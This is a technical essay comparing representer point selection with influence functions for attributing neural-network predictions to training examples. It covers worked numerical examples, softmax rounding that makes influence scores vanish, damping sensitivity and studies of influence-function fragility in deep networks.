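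The diagnosis is plausible, but the repetition adds little support. In *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, Sui, Wu and Sanner found that RPS returns nearly identical lists for all test images with the same predicted class. In their CIFAR-10 illustration, four test images have the same top three training images in the same order. They attribute this to the product $\alpha_i f_i$, which does not depend on the test image and varies far more than $f_t$ does within a class. RPS might therefore have listed the same four photographs for almost any 12 images that the network took for deer. Correcting the four labels and retraining would be a better test.

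A conference reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues had a different objection, that viewers have to work out for themselves why a training image is inhibitory. The reviewer wanted a heat map on the training image to mark what made it inhibitory, for example the unlabelled antelopes. The paper's heat maps mark the test image instead. The decomposition holds for every input, so Yeh and colleagues could differentiate both sides with respect to the test image's pixels. This splits the network's sensitivity to each pixel into one map per training example. For a photograph of a zebra, the training image with the clearest face gave the map most focused on the zebra's face.

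Pruthi and colleagues point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that a representer value explains the score and not the loss, so an excitatory training example is helpful when the network classifies the test example correctly and harmful when it does not. If the network mistakes an antelope for a deer, a training example that raises the deer logit increases the loss. They add that it is unclear how to use RPS to explain a loss. RPS can, however, split the gap between two logits among the training examples. Subtracting each training example's antelope value from its deer value gives its share of the deer logit's lead, which is closer to what someone investigating the mistake wants to know.

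### Explaining a network that is already trained

Most trained networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they lack the right penalty or because training stopped too soon. Retraining the whole network with the penalty could produce a network that behaves differently, so Yeh and colleagues refit only the last layer:

1. Run every training example through the network, and store its last-layer features and output probabilities.
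2. Starting from the existing $W$, minimise the cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities plus $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$. This problem is convex.
3. Compute $\alpha_i$ from the residuals of the refitted layer.
4. For each test example, multiply $\alpha_i$ by the dot product of $f_i$ and $f_t$.
5. Check that the shares add up to the logit.

Madsen and colleagues remark that RPS could count as an intrinsic method, one built into the model from the start, because it depends on a regularised last layer. Refitting that layer makes RPS usable on a network that someone else trained.

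Step 2 requires more precision than ordinary training. If the optimiser stops while the gradient is still some small matrix $g$, then

$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i^\top + \frac{g}{2\lambda},$$

and the last term belongs to no training example. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it is 500 times the leftover gradient. Yeh and colleagues therefore use gradient descent with a line search, or L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients. A software implementation, DEEL's *Representer Point Selection*, also uses a line search and by default makes 100 passes through the data. A fixed number of passes does not guarantee a small gradient, which is one reason not to skip step 5.

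Yeh and colleagues ran this check on CIFAR-10 with the convolutional network VGG-16 and $\lambda = 0.001$. They added up the representer values for each image, applied the softmax, and compared the result with the network's output. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, and the procedure took less than a minute.

The check shows that the sums reproduce the network's probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about the logits, which representer values break down. Most of the probabilities compared were close to 0 or 1, where even a large change in the gap between logits barely changes the probability. In a two-class network, for example, a logit lead of 8 gives a probability of 0.9997 and a lead of 12 gives 0.99999. The refit also changes the logits in a way that comparing probabilities cannot detect. Each example's softmax residuals sum to zero across the classes, and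 so do its weights, so the refitted logits always sum to zero. The original logits need not sum to zero, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

Both Sui and colleagues and Pruthi and colleagues object that the refitted layer is a different model, so the explanation may not be faithful to the original. Sui and colleagues also found that the top-ranked images change with $\lambda$. A close match between the two models' probabilities partly answers the objection, because the models then make nearly the same predictions. It does not show that the training examples contributed to the original weights in the proportions that RPS reports.

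The refit also changes the weights so that each one measures how far the refitted layer's output is from the old network's, and the label no longer appears in the formula (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023, *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*). Suppose a training image has the label "cat", the old network gives "cat" a probability of 0.70 and the refitted layer gives it 0.65. The residual is −0.05, whereas measured against the label it would be −0.35. A wrong label can therefore affect the weight only through its effect on the old network. An implementation that refits to the old outputs but computes the weights from the labels makes the decomposition invalid, because the gradient is zero only for the loss that the refit minimised.

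### What the calculation costs

Yeh and colleagues timed both methods on 50 randomly chosen test images, scoring every training example for each image. The times below are in seconds. AwA is Animals with Attributes, a dataset of animal photographs.

| Dataset | Influence functions, per test image | RPS, one-off refit | RPS, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| AwA | 173 | 12.4 | 0.19 |

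For all 50 CIFAR-10 images, this comes to about 3.7 hours for influence functions and 12 seconds for RPS. The influence-function times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 248 seconds on CIFAR-10. RPS is fast because, after the refit, a new test image requires only one pass through the network and one dot product per training example.

These figures date from 2018, and influence functions have become much faster since. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that Schioppa and colleagues sped them up by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 with Arnoldi iteration, an algorithm that finds the Hessian's largest eigenvalues and the matching eigenvectors. The method then compares gradients only along those directions. A thousandfold speed-up would cut 267 seconds to 0.27, close to the time for RPS, but the method gains this speed by discarding the flat directions, which can carry useful information. Restricting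 influence functions to the last layer, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did, also makes them much faster. Much of the gap in the table therefore comes from how Yeh and colleagues computed the influence scores, rather than from influence functions themselves.

### A worked example with both methods

Consider a model with a single weight $\theta$, which multiplies a single feature. It has two training examples, with features 1 and 2, and the target for both is 1. The loss is half the squared error and $\lambda$ is 0.25, so the objective is

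$$J(\theta)=\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12(2\theta-1)^2\Big]+0.25\,\theta^2 .$$

Its derivative is $3\theta - 1.5$, which is zero at $\theta = 0.5$. The model predicts 0.5 for example 1 and 1 for example 2, so the residuals are −0.5 and 0. Since $2\lambda n = 1$, the weights are $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. For a test input with feature 1, the model predicts 0.5, and example 1 accounts for all of it with a representer value of 0.5.

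If we remove example 1 and refit, keeping the factor $1/n$ at one half so that the penalty counts as much as before relative to example 2, the derivative becomes $2.5\theta - 1$ and the new weight is $\theta = 0.4$. The prediction falls by only 0.1, even though example 1's representer value accounted for all of it.

Example 2 accounts for the difference. With example 1 in the training set, the model fitted example 2 perfectly, so example 2's residual and its share of the test prediction were both zero. Without example 1, the penalty lowers $\theta$ until the model predicts 0.8 for example 2. Its residual is −0.2, its weight is 0.2, and its share of the test prediction is $0.2 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.4$.

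The influence calculation comes close to the true effect. The Hessian is 3 and the gradient of example 1's loss is −0.5, so the derivative of $\theta$ with respect to extra weight on example 1 is $0.5/3$. Removing the example changes its weight by $-1/2$, so $\theta$ falls by an estimated 0.083.

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe another score, the Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing an example over all possible subsets of the other training examples, giving each subset size equal weight. For this prediction, example 1's Shapley value is 0.3, the average of its effect with example 2 present (0.1) and absent (0.5).

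| Score for the test prediction of 0.5 | Example 1 | Example 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fall when the example is removed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Influence estimate of that fall | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Removing both examples lowers the prediction by 0.5, five times the sum of the two separate removal effects. Unlike removal effects, representer values and Shapley values each add up to the whole prediction, a property Tsai and colleagues call efficiency, but they divide it differently.

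The shares are not uniquely determined by the requirement that they add up to the prediction. In this example, any pair of weights with $\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2 = 0.5$ gives $\theta = 0.5$ and reproduces every prediction the model can make. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.25$, example 2 would account for the whole prediction. Tsai and colleagues prove that the weights are not unique whenever the matrix of similarities between training examples has a null space, as it must when there are more examples than features. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, far more than the number of last-layer features in a typical network. RPS chooses weights proportional to the residuals, and Tsai and colleagues defend that choice on the grounds that those weights reflect how sensitive the loss is to each prediction. This is a sensible convention, but step 5 of the refitting procedure cannot confirm it.

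### Why a share differs from a removal effect

For a model with a single logit, the two scores have almost the same formula:

$$\text{representer value} = -\frac{r_i}{n}\,f_t^\top(2\lambda I)^{-1}f_i, \qquad \text{estimated fall on removal} = -\frac{r_i}{n}\,f_t^\top H^{-1}f_i .$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian for the last layer alone, which is the sum of $2\lambda I$ from the penalty and the curvature of the training losses. A representer value is therefore what the influence formula would give if the penalty were the only source of curvature. Tsai and colleagues make a similar comparison when they write an influence score as the product of the derivative of the training example's loss and a similarity computed with the inverse Hessian.

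In the worked example, $-r_1 f_1 f_t/n$ is 0.25. Dividing it by the penalty's curvature, 0.5, gives the representer value of 0.5. Dividing it by the full curvature, 3, gives the influence estimate of 0.083. Dividing it by 2.5, the curvature that remains without example 1, gives the true removal effect of 0.1.

A representer value equals the fall in the logit if example $i$'s term were removed from the sum while every other residual stayed fixed. Retraining without example $i$ also changes the other residuals, because the other examples' predictions change when $W$ moves, and the refitted layer therefore settles at different weights. The curvature of the training losses describes how those residuals change with the predictions.

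With one feature, the change of curvature divides every score by the same number, so both methods rank the examples identically. With several features, they can disagree even about whether an example matters. For instance, with the same loss, $\lambda$ and targets, giving example 1 the features $(1,0)$ and example 2 the features $(1,1)$ produces fitted weights of $(0.6, 0.2)$. For a test input with features $(0,1)$, the model predicts 0.2, and example 1 has a representer value of exactly zero because its features are orthogonal to the test input's. But removing example 1 raises the prediction to 0.33. Both examples had been raising the first weight. With only example 2 left, the fit uses both weights equally, so the second weight grows. The influence formula predicts a rise of 0.08, which is too small but in the right direction.

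This model has no lower layers, so the disagreement cannot come from training effects that a last-layer score misses, and it would remain in a network whose feature map never changed. The disagreement may also help explain why deleting the top 50 examples by RPS had less effect than random deletion on MNLI. A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues had proposed a similar test in 2018, which was to remove the examples with the largest representer values, positive or negative, in steps of 5 percent, retrain after each step, and see when the network gets the test example wrong.

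For some last layers, the exact removal effect is cheap. Frogner (2011), in *Regularized Least Squares*, notes that with squared error and an L2 penalty, computing the leave-one-out errors for an entire training set costs about as much as fitting the model once. The residual on example $i$ after the model is refitted without it is

$$\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = \frac1n f_i^\top H^{-1} f_i .$$

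In the one-feature example, $h_1$ is $1/6$, so the residual on example 1 goes from −0.5 to −0.6. The prediction is then 0.4, the same as after refitting. With cross-entropy, the curvature changes with the weights, so this shortcut is only approximate.

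## Why influence scores vanish on confident predictions

The claim that RPS is more numerically stable than influence functions comes from one experiment by Yeh and colleagues. They picked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random, scored every training example for each image with both methods, and recorded the largest absolute score per image. For more than 300 images, the largest influence score was exactly zero, so the training examples could not be ranked. For roughly 200 more, it was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸. The representer values were larger, more evenly spread and never all zero.

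Yeh and colleagues saw the same effect in a toy problem. A small ReLU network learned to separate two groups of points in the plane with a wide gap between them. For the test point they show, every training point had an influence score of exactly zero. RPS selected points near the boundary, with positive values for the test point's own class and negative values for the other class. They explain that an influence score depends on the loss, which can be flat around a confident prediction, while a representer value depends on activations. This explanation is correct, but it leaves open why the scores reach exactly zero and whether avoiding the zeros requires a different method.

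### From a small residual to an exact zero

Both residuals in the influence on the loss, $r_t$ for the test example and $r_i$ for the training example, depend on the margin $m$, which measures how far the correct class's logit exceeds the others combined:

$$m = a_y - \log\sum_{c\neq y} e^{a_c}.$$

The residual for the correct class is $-1/(1+e^{m})$, or about $-e^{-m}$ when the margin is large. A margin of 10 gives −0.00005 and a margin of 20 gives −0.000000002. Since the test residual $r_t$ is a factor in every training example's score, all the scores are zero when it is zero.

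In exact arithmetic the residual never reaches zero, but on a computer it does. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trace this to how standard software computes a softmax. It first subtracts the largest logit from all of them to keep the exponentials from overflowing. For a correct prediction with margin $m$, the denominator is then $1+e^{-m}$. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) gives the rounding rule that a number added to 1 disappears if it is smaller than half the gap between 1 and the next representable number. In single precision, half the gap is $2^{-24}$, so once the margin passes about 16.6, the denominator rounds to 1, the probability is exactly 1 and the residual is exactly 0. The threshold is 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and 36.7 in double precision.

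Prieto and colleagues named this failure Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). They found that it set the gradients of a large fraction of the training examples to zero in small networks trained on modular addition without regularisation. Examples with zero gradients have zero influence on every test case.

With a softmax over several classes, however, only the correct class's residual collapses to zero. The code computes the other residuals without adding them to 1, so they stay nonzero until the margin reaches about 88. Barron and colleagues give the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The true residuals are about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct class and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the others. Standard code returns zero for the correct class and the right values for the rest. An influence score computed from these residuals is nonzero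 but wrong, because the test gradient is missing the correct class's term. This can change the ranking without any warning in the output.

Rounding at a margin of 16.6 therefore cannot fully explain the zeros on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Underflow probably explains the rest. Single precision represents numbers down to about 10⁻³⁸ at full accuracy and rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. If the features and the inverse Hessian contribute a factor near one, a score of 10⁻³⁵ requires the margins of the test and training images to add up to about 80, such as 40 each. The 200 images with scores between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸ were close to the limit, and the 300 with exact zeros had probably passed it. For the toy classifier, rounding alone could explain the zeros if the network had a single sigmoid output.

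Barron and colleagues remove some of this problem by rewriting the loss so that the code never adds $e^{-m}$ to 1 directly, which keeps the residuals accurate up to a margin of about 88. The scores would still be tiny, and correctly so, because if a network gives the right answer with a margin of 20, removing one of 50,000 training examples will usually change the loss by almost nothing.

### Why representer values survive

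A representer value contains the training residual $r_i$ but not the test residual $r_t$, so the network's confidence about the test image does not shrink it. The values add up to the logit, so they cannot all be zero unless the logit is zero. With 50,000 training examples and a logit of 10, at least one value must have a magnitude of 0.0002 or more.

The L2 penalty keeps the training residuals from vanishing by limiting how large the margins grow. Suppose every training example has the same label and the same features, with a squared norm of 50, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The penalty and the loss balance at a logit of about 8, where the residual is −0.0003. Its magnitude is about 5,000 times that of the smallest non-zero residual that single precision can produce by subtracting a probability from 1.

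Some of the stability that Yeh and colleagues observed may therefore come from the penalty. In their timing tests, they refitted the last layer for RPS but computed influence functions on the original network. If they did the same when comparing the sizes of the scores, they computed the influence scores at the original network's larger margins.

RPS also has a rounding problem. When the refit uses the old network's outputs as targets, each residual is the difference between two nearly equal probabilities, and the subtraction loses precision. Barron and colleagues call this Softmax Cancellation. In their example, two sets of three logits differ by at most 10⁻⁷, and standard code makes one residual almost three times too small and gives another the wrong sign. A representer value computed from such a residual could make an excitatory example look inhibitory. The affected values are tiny, so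 the examples at the top of the ranking should be unaffected.

### When the two scores give the same ranking

The link between the two scores is simplest for a binary classifier whose last layer has one weight vector $w$ and no bias. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the network gives to example $j$'s correct label. As before, the last-layer Hessian $H$ is $2\lambda I$ from the penalty plus the curvature of the training losses, which here is

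$$C = \frac1n\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,f_j f_j^\top .$$

If $C$ is small beside the penalty in every direction, then $H \approx 2\lambda I$, and the influence on the loss becomes

$$-\,r_t r_i\, f_t^\top H^{-1} f_i \;\approx\; -\frac{r_t r_i}{2\lambda}\, f_t^\top f_i \;=\; n\, r_t\left(-\frac{r_i}{2\lambda n}\, f_i^\top f_t\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the representer value. In this limit, the influence score is the representer value multiplied by $n\,r_t$, a factor that is the same for every training example. The two methods therefore rank the training examples in the same order when $r_t$ is positive and in reverse order when it is negative. The only numerical advantage of RPS is that it leaves out $r_t$.

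The limit rarely holds for a confident network. In the table's example, all $n$ training examples have the label 1 and a single feature equal to 1, and the test example is identical to them. Each row uses the value of $\lambda$ that produces the logit in the first column.

| Fitted logit | Probability | Loss curvature ÷ penalty curvature | $n$ × representer value | Influence on the logit | Influence on the loss |
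|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.095 | −0.045 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 5.0 | 5 | 0.84 | −0.0056 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 10 | 10 | 0.91 | −0.000041 |

At a logit of 0.1, the limit predicts an influence on the loss of −0.048, close to the actual −0.045. At a logit of 10, it predicts −0.00045, which is 11 times too large. The same thing happens with many features. If the last layer classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the stationary condition by $w$ gives

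$$\frac{w^\top C\,w}{2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2} = \frac{\sum_i |r_i|\,m_i\,(p_i m_i)}{\sum_i |r_i|\,m_i}.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of $p_i m_i$. When margins are around 10, the losses contribute about ten times as much curvature along $w$ as the penalty, so $H$ is far from $2\lambda I$. Heavy damping can make the two rankings agree again because it outweighs the loss curvature.

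For one CIFAR-10 test image, Yeh and colleagues plotted each training image's influence score against its representer value. By both measures, dogs were helpful and horses were harmful. But some training images had a large representer value and an influence score of zero, while others had a small representer value and a large influence score. A common factor of $r_t$ could not produce both patterns.

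The last two columns of the table differ only by the factor $r_t$, whether or not the limit holds. As the network becomes more confident, the influence on the loss falls toward zero, while the influence on the logit levels off near 1.

### Measuring the logit or the margin

Influence functions work for any differentiable output, so users can avoid the test residual by measuring something other than the loss. For binary classifiers, Park and colleagues call the raw logit the natural choice. For more than two classes, their method TRAK measures $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the correct class, which is the margin $m$. Like representer values, TRAK's scores contain the factor $1-p_i$ for the training example but no test residual. Wang and colleagues also typically measure the correct-class margin for classifiers in their work on ASTRA. Software should compute the margin directly from the logits, since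 a probability that has rounded to 1 would cause a division by zero.

Other researchers still measure the loss, sometimes with excellent results. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) allows any measurement, but its experiments use the loss. The method differentiates through the entire training run to get the exact influence of each example's weight. When they removed random sets of 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96.

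The high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, always falls as the margin $m$ rises. For a given test example, ranking retrained networks by loss therefore reverses their ranking by margin. The LDS depends only on ranks, so the choice between loss and margin cannot affect it, except through rounding or averaging over several training runs.

Measuring influence on the loss instead of the margin can greatly change the estimated size of an effect. Suppose deleting a group of training examples lowers a test example's margin from 12 to 2. Even if an influence calculation predicts this fall perfectly, the slope of the logistic loss at a margin of 12 implies that the loss will rise by only 0.00006, when it actually rises by 0.13, about 2,000 times as much. Higher numerical precision does not help, because the loss curve is nearly flat at a margin of 12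 and much steeper near 2.

The loss is still the better choice when the aim is to reduce errors over a whole test set, because the factor $r_t$ gives more weight to test examples that the network gets wrong or is unsure about. A near-zero score for a confident, correct prediction suits that aim, and is unhelpful only when the user asks why the network made that particular prediction.

Measuring the logit does not remove the training residual. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested removing it as well. They measured every test query by its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and compared training gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss with training gradients of the log-odds. For each token, the cross-entropy gradient equals the log-odds gradient multiplied by $1-p$. With cross-entropy gradients, a document's score therefore gives little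 weight to text that the model predicts confidently, even if that text states the fact in question.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. In one setting, a plain dot product of gradients recovered 1 percent of the right documents with cross-entropy and 35 percent with log-odds. Using log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 100 percent. In a deletion test on a separate collection of factual documents, they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest. At the largest number of deletions, this cut the model's accuracy by 8 percent when TRAK's scores included the factor $1-p$ and by 40 percent when they didn't.

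Without the training residual, the score is no longer a derivative of the training objective. If an example's residual is zero, giving it slightly more weight does not move the parameters. But a large deletion also changes the residuals of the remaining examples. In the earlier model with two training examples, example 2 had a residual of zero until example 1 was removed, and then it accounted for the whole prediction. Log-odds gradients may do better in deletion tests because they give credit to examples like this. Representer values contain $r_i$, so RPS would also give such examples a score of zero.

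This also weakens the reason Madsen and colleagues give for calling RPS more stable. They point to the training gradient, but it shrinks only because $r_i$ does, and both scores contain $r_i$. The lists of zeros come mainly from the test residual, which appears only because the user chose to measure the loss. Measuring the logit or margin instead removes that residual, and the user can keep influence functions. RPS still has two numerical advantages. Its penalty keeps the training residuals from all vanishing, and it doesn't require inverting a Hessian.

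## Sensitivity to damping, regularisation and architecture

Measuring influence on the logit keeps the scores from vanishing, but they still require the inverse Hessian and depend on the damping, the regularisation used in training, and the network's depth and width. Representer values do not require the inverse Hessian, but they depend on the regularisation strength λ.

### Tests on networks of increasing size

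*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) gave influence functions a reputation for failing in deep networks. Its first experiment used a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. The network's whole Hessian is small enough to invert directly, which rules out errors from approximate inversion.

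They trained the network for 60,000 steps, picked the test flower with the highest loss, and computed influence scores for the training flowers. To find the true effect of a training flower, they removed it and trained the network for another 7,500 steps from its existing weights. They compared predicted and actual effects for the top 16.6 percent of training flowers.

The Spearman (rank) correlation was 0.97 for training with weight decay and 0.508 for training without it. The Hessian had no inverse in the second case, so the experiment used damping of 0.001. Weight decay and damping both add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but only weight decay changes the objective that the retrained network minimises. Without weight decay, a network moves very slowly along nearly flat directions, and how far it gets depends on when training stops. Damping makes the formula predict a fixed distance,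 which need not match how far the retrained network moves. With weight decay, the objective itself curves in those directions, so the formula estimates the same minimum that retraining approaches.

Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the predicted sizes of the parameter changes became especially inaccurate beyond five layers. Stronger weight decay helped. In one deeper network, increasing it from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

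Basu and colleagues partly attribute the errors to high curvature, because the Hessian's largest eigenvalue grew with depth. A large eigenvalue cannot fully explain them. Multiplying the whole objective by ten makes both the eigenvalues and the gradients ten times larger, so the location of the minimum and the predicted parameter change stay the same. The influence formula becomes inaccurate when curvature changes as the parameters move, which may happen more in deeper networks.

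The experiments on larger networks used a stochastic approximation of the inverse. The table gives Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss, calculated over the 40 training images with the highest influence scores.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
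| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlation is lower for the deeper networks and always higher with weight decay. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks have a higher correlation without weight decay. Each correlation is imprecise because it comes from one test image and 40 deletions, which gives a standard error of about 0.16 if the true correlation is zero.

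The correlation also depended on the choice of examples. For the small CNN with weight decay, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It fell sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images from the 30th percentile of influence scores instead of the top. This drop matters to a user who adds up scores over the whole dataset, though it may not matter to one who looks only at the highest-scoring images.

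### Whether the retraining was a fair test

Basu and colleagues obtained their true effects by continuing to train from the existing weights. They defended this by reporting that retraining from scratch gave similar parameters and correlations. Bae and colleagues later found large differences between the two kinds of retraining, and argued that damped influence scores estimate something different from both.

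An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, shows how continued training can give misleading results. Basu and colleagues removed single images, trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes through the data, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test images. When they ran the same two extra passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect as large as 0.679, so the low correlations provide little evidence about the influence scores.

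Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing, but they agreed that regularisation helps.

However, Epifano and colleagues tested a different claim from Basu and colleagues. They computed influence for the last layer only, and retrained only that layer after each deletion. Fitting the last layer to fixed features is a convex problem regardless of the network's depth. In their depth experiment, every hidden layer had five units, so the last layer always had 15 weights, excluding biases. A null result in this setting suggests that depth does little harm to last-layer influence estimates. Basu and colleagues inverted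 the Hessian of the whole network, where extra layers add parameters and make the objective less convex.

On larger datasets, the two studies mostly agree. Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and accuracy dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew. They suspect that retraining is the cause. As training continued, the test loss changed smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which they take as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. Deleting one example also has a much smaller effect on MNIST, where it makes up only 0.002 percent of the data, than on Iris, where it makes up 0.7 percent.

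They also object to Spearman correlation, giving two examples in which it is about 0.85. In one, the predicted and actual changes agree closely apart from their scale, and in the other they differ a great deal. This is a good reason not to treat a high rank correlation as proof that the predicted sizes are right. It does not help explain the low correlations, because a measure that is insensitive to errors in size should make the scores look better.

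### Depth matters more than width

The LDS experiments by Hong and colleagues give a better test of size because they are much less affected by noise from single deletions. For each network, the researchers removed random halves of the training data and averaged the results over 50 seeds, and they always scored the whole network.

Increasing the depth from one hidden layer to four and then eight lowered the LDS for every version of the influence score, including the one with the full Hessian. Changing the width from 32 to 64 to 128 units made a smaller difference. The depth effect that Basu and colleagues reported therefore also appears in this better test, but the width effect is much less certain. These results come from small tanh networks trained on 8-by-8 images of digits, and the width experiment used a single hidden layer.

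Depth also changes which approximation lowers LDS the most. The table shows how much each of four approximations contributes to the total fall in LDS from the full Hessian to K-FAC. The networks had 16 units per layer and were trained for 100 passes through the data.

| Simplification | 1 layer | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton in place of the Hessian | 12% | 40% | 19% |
| Ignoring curvature between layers | 9% | 25% | 26% |
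| Using K-FAC's eigenvectors within each layer | 34% | 12% | 30% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues as well | 46% | 24% | 24% |

EK-FAC corrects only the last of these. In the eight-layer network, also trained for 1,000 passes, ignoring curvature between layers accounted for 47 percent of the fall, more than any other simplification. A user who applies EK-FAC to a deep network may therefore get a poor score whatever damping they choose, because the other simplifications remain.

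An approximation can also be close to the Hessian and still worsen the ranking. The switch to Gauss-Newton caused most of the fall in LDS after 10 passes but accounted for only 3.5 percent of the total approximation error. Hong and colleagues measured that error by applying the approximate inverse to training gradients, multiplying the result by the true Hessian and checking how closely this recovered the original gradients.

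### How damping can reverse a ranking

Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.0001 in another, and the test gradient's components along them are 1 and 0.01. Training example A has a gradient of 1 in the steep direction only, and B has a gradient of 0.1 in the flat direction only. Ignoring the sign, their influence scores are as follows:

| Damping $\delta$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 10 |
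| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.010 |

Example B's score is a hundred times example A's without damping but a tenth of A's when damping is 0.1, even though the examples and the network are the same.

In their study of hyperparameter sensitivity, Wang, Deng and colleagues tested six attribution methods on digits, photographs and text, using 50 retrained models to measure the LDS. The threefold improvement from raising damping to 0.01 occurred with the conjugate-gradient version of influence functions. The study's default damping values came from earlier papers and were 0.00001 for explicit inversion of the last-layer Hessian, 0.001 for LiSSA and 0.01 for conjugate gradient. All three are meant to give an influence score, but their defaults differ by a factor of up to 1,000.

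The best settings also varied by task. For one method, scores from the fifth epoch worked best on MNIST but poorly on photographs. Networks trained for longer sometimes gave less accurate scores, and Wang, Deng and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

Damping also interacts with gradient projection, which shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. Park and colleagues had been puzzled that their method, TRAK, sometimes got worse when they kept more dimensions. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that this happened only when damping was too low. Keeping more dimensions brings the matrix being inverted closer to singular, but with enough damping the extra dimensions improved the LDS.

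*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) gives a mathematical account of part of this interaction. Without damping, a projection preserves influence scores exactly only if it has at least as many dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix. With damping, the number needed depends on the effective dimension, usually defined as

$$\sum_k \frac{h_k}{h_k+\delta}.$$

A direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension if its curvature is well above $\delta$, and almost 0 if it is well below. For example, 100 directions with a curvature of 1 and 10,000 with a curvature of 0.0001 give a rank of 10,100, but an effective dimension of only 198 when $\delta = 0.01$. Heavier damping therefore reduces the compute needed for projection, but the projected score approximates a more heavily damped score, which may not be the one the user wanted.

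### Choosing damping without retraining

Tuning damping by LDS takes a lot of computation, so Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a rule that uses only the original model. In their analysis, they replace the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, which is the average over the training examples of each gradient multiplied by its transpose.

Let $h_k$ be the eigenvalues of this matrix and $g_k$ the components of the test example's margin gradient along its eigenvectors. The rule uses the quantities

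$$t_m = \sum_k \frac{h_k\, g_k^2}{(h_k+\delta)^m}, \qquad \xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}} .$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $\xi$ cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 only if $h_k+\delta$ is the same for every direction that contributes to the sums, so it approaches 1 when damping is much larger than the differences in curvature. The user computes $\xi$ for a set of validation examples at several damping values and chooses the value at which the average is closest to 0.5.

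Here is how $\xi$ behaves with a steep direction, where the curvature and squared test gradient are both 1, and a flat direction, where both are 0.0001.

| Damping $\delta$ | $\xi$ | Multiplier in the flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 909 |
| 0.0014 | 0.50 | 667 |
| 0.002 | 0.69 | 476 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 99 |

The rule gives a damping value of 0.0014, which cuts the flat direction's multiplier to a fifteenth of its undamped value but does not eliminate it. The ASTRA experiments support this sort of compromise, since they found useful information in flat directions.

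Theory only partly supports the rule. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a little damping improves a version of the LDS for most test examples. They also derive a condition under which more damping would still help, with $\xi$ on one side. Computing the other side requires retrained models, so they replace it with 0.5, which they chose because it worked. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, because $\xi$ changes steeply in that range.

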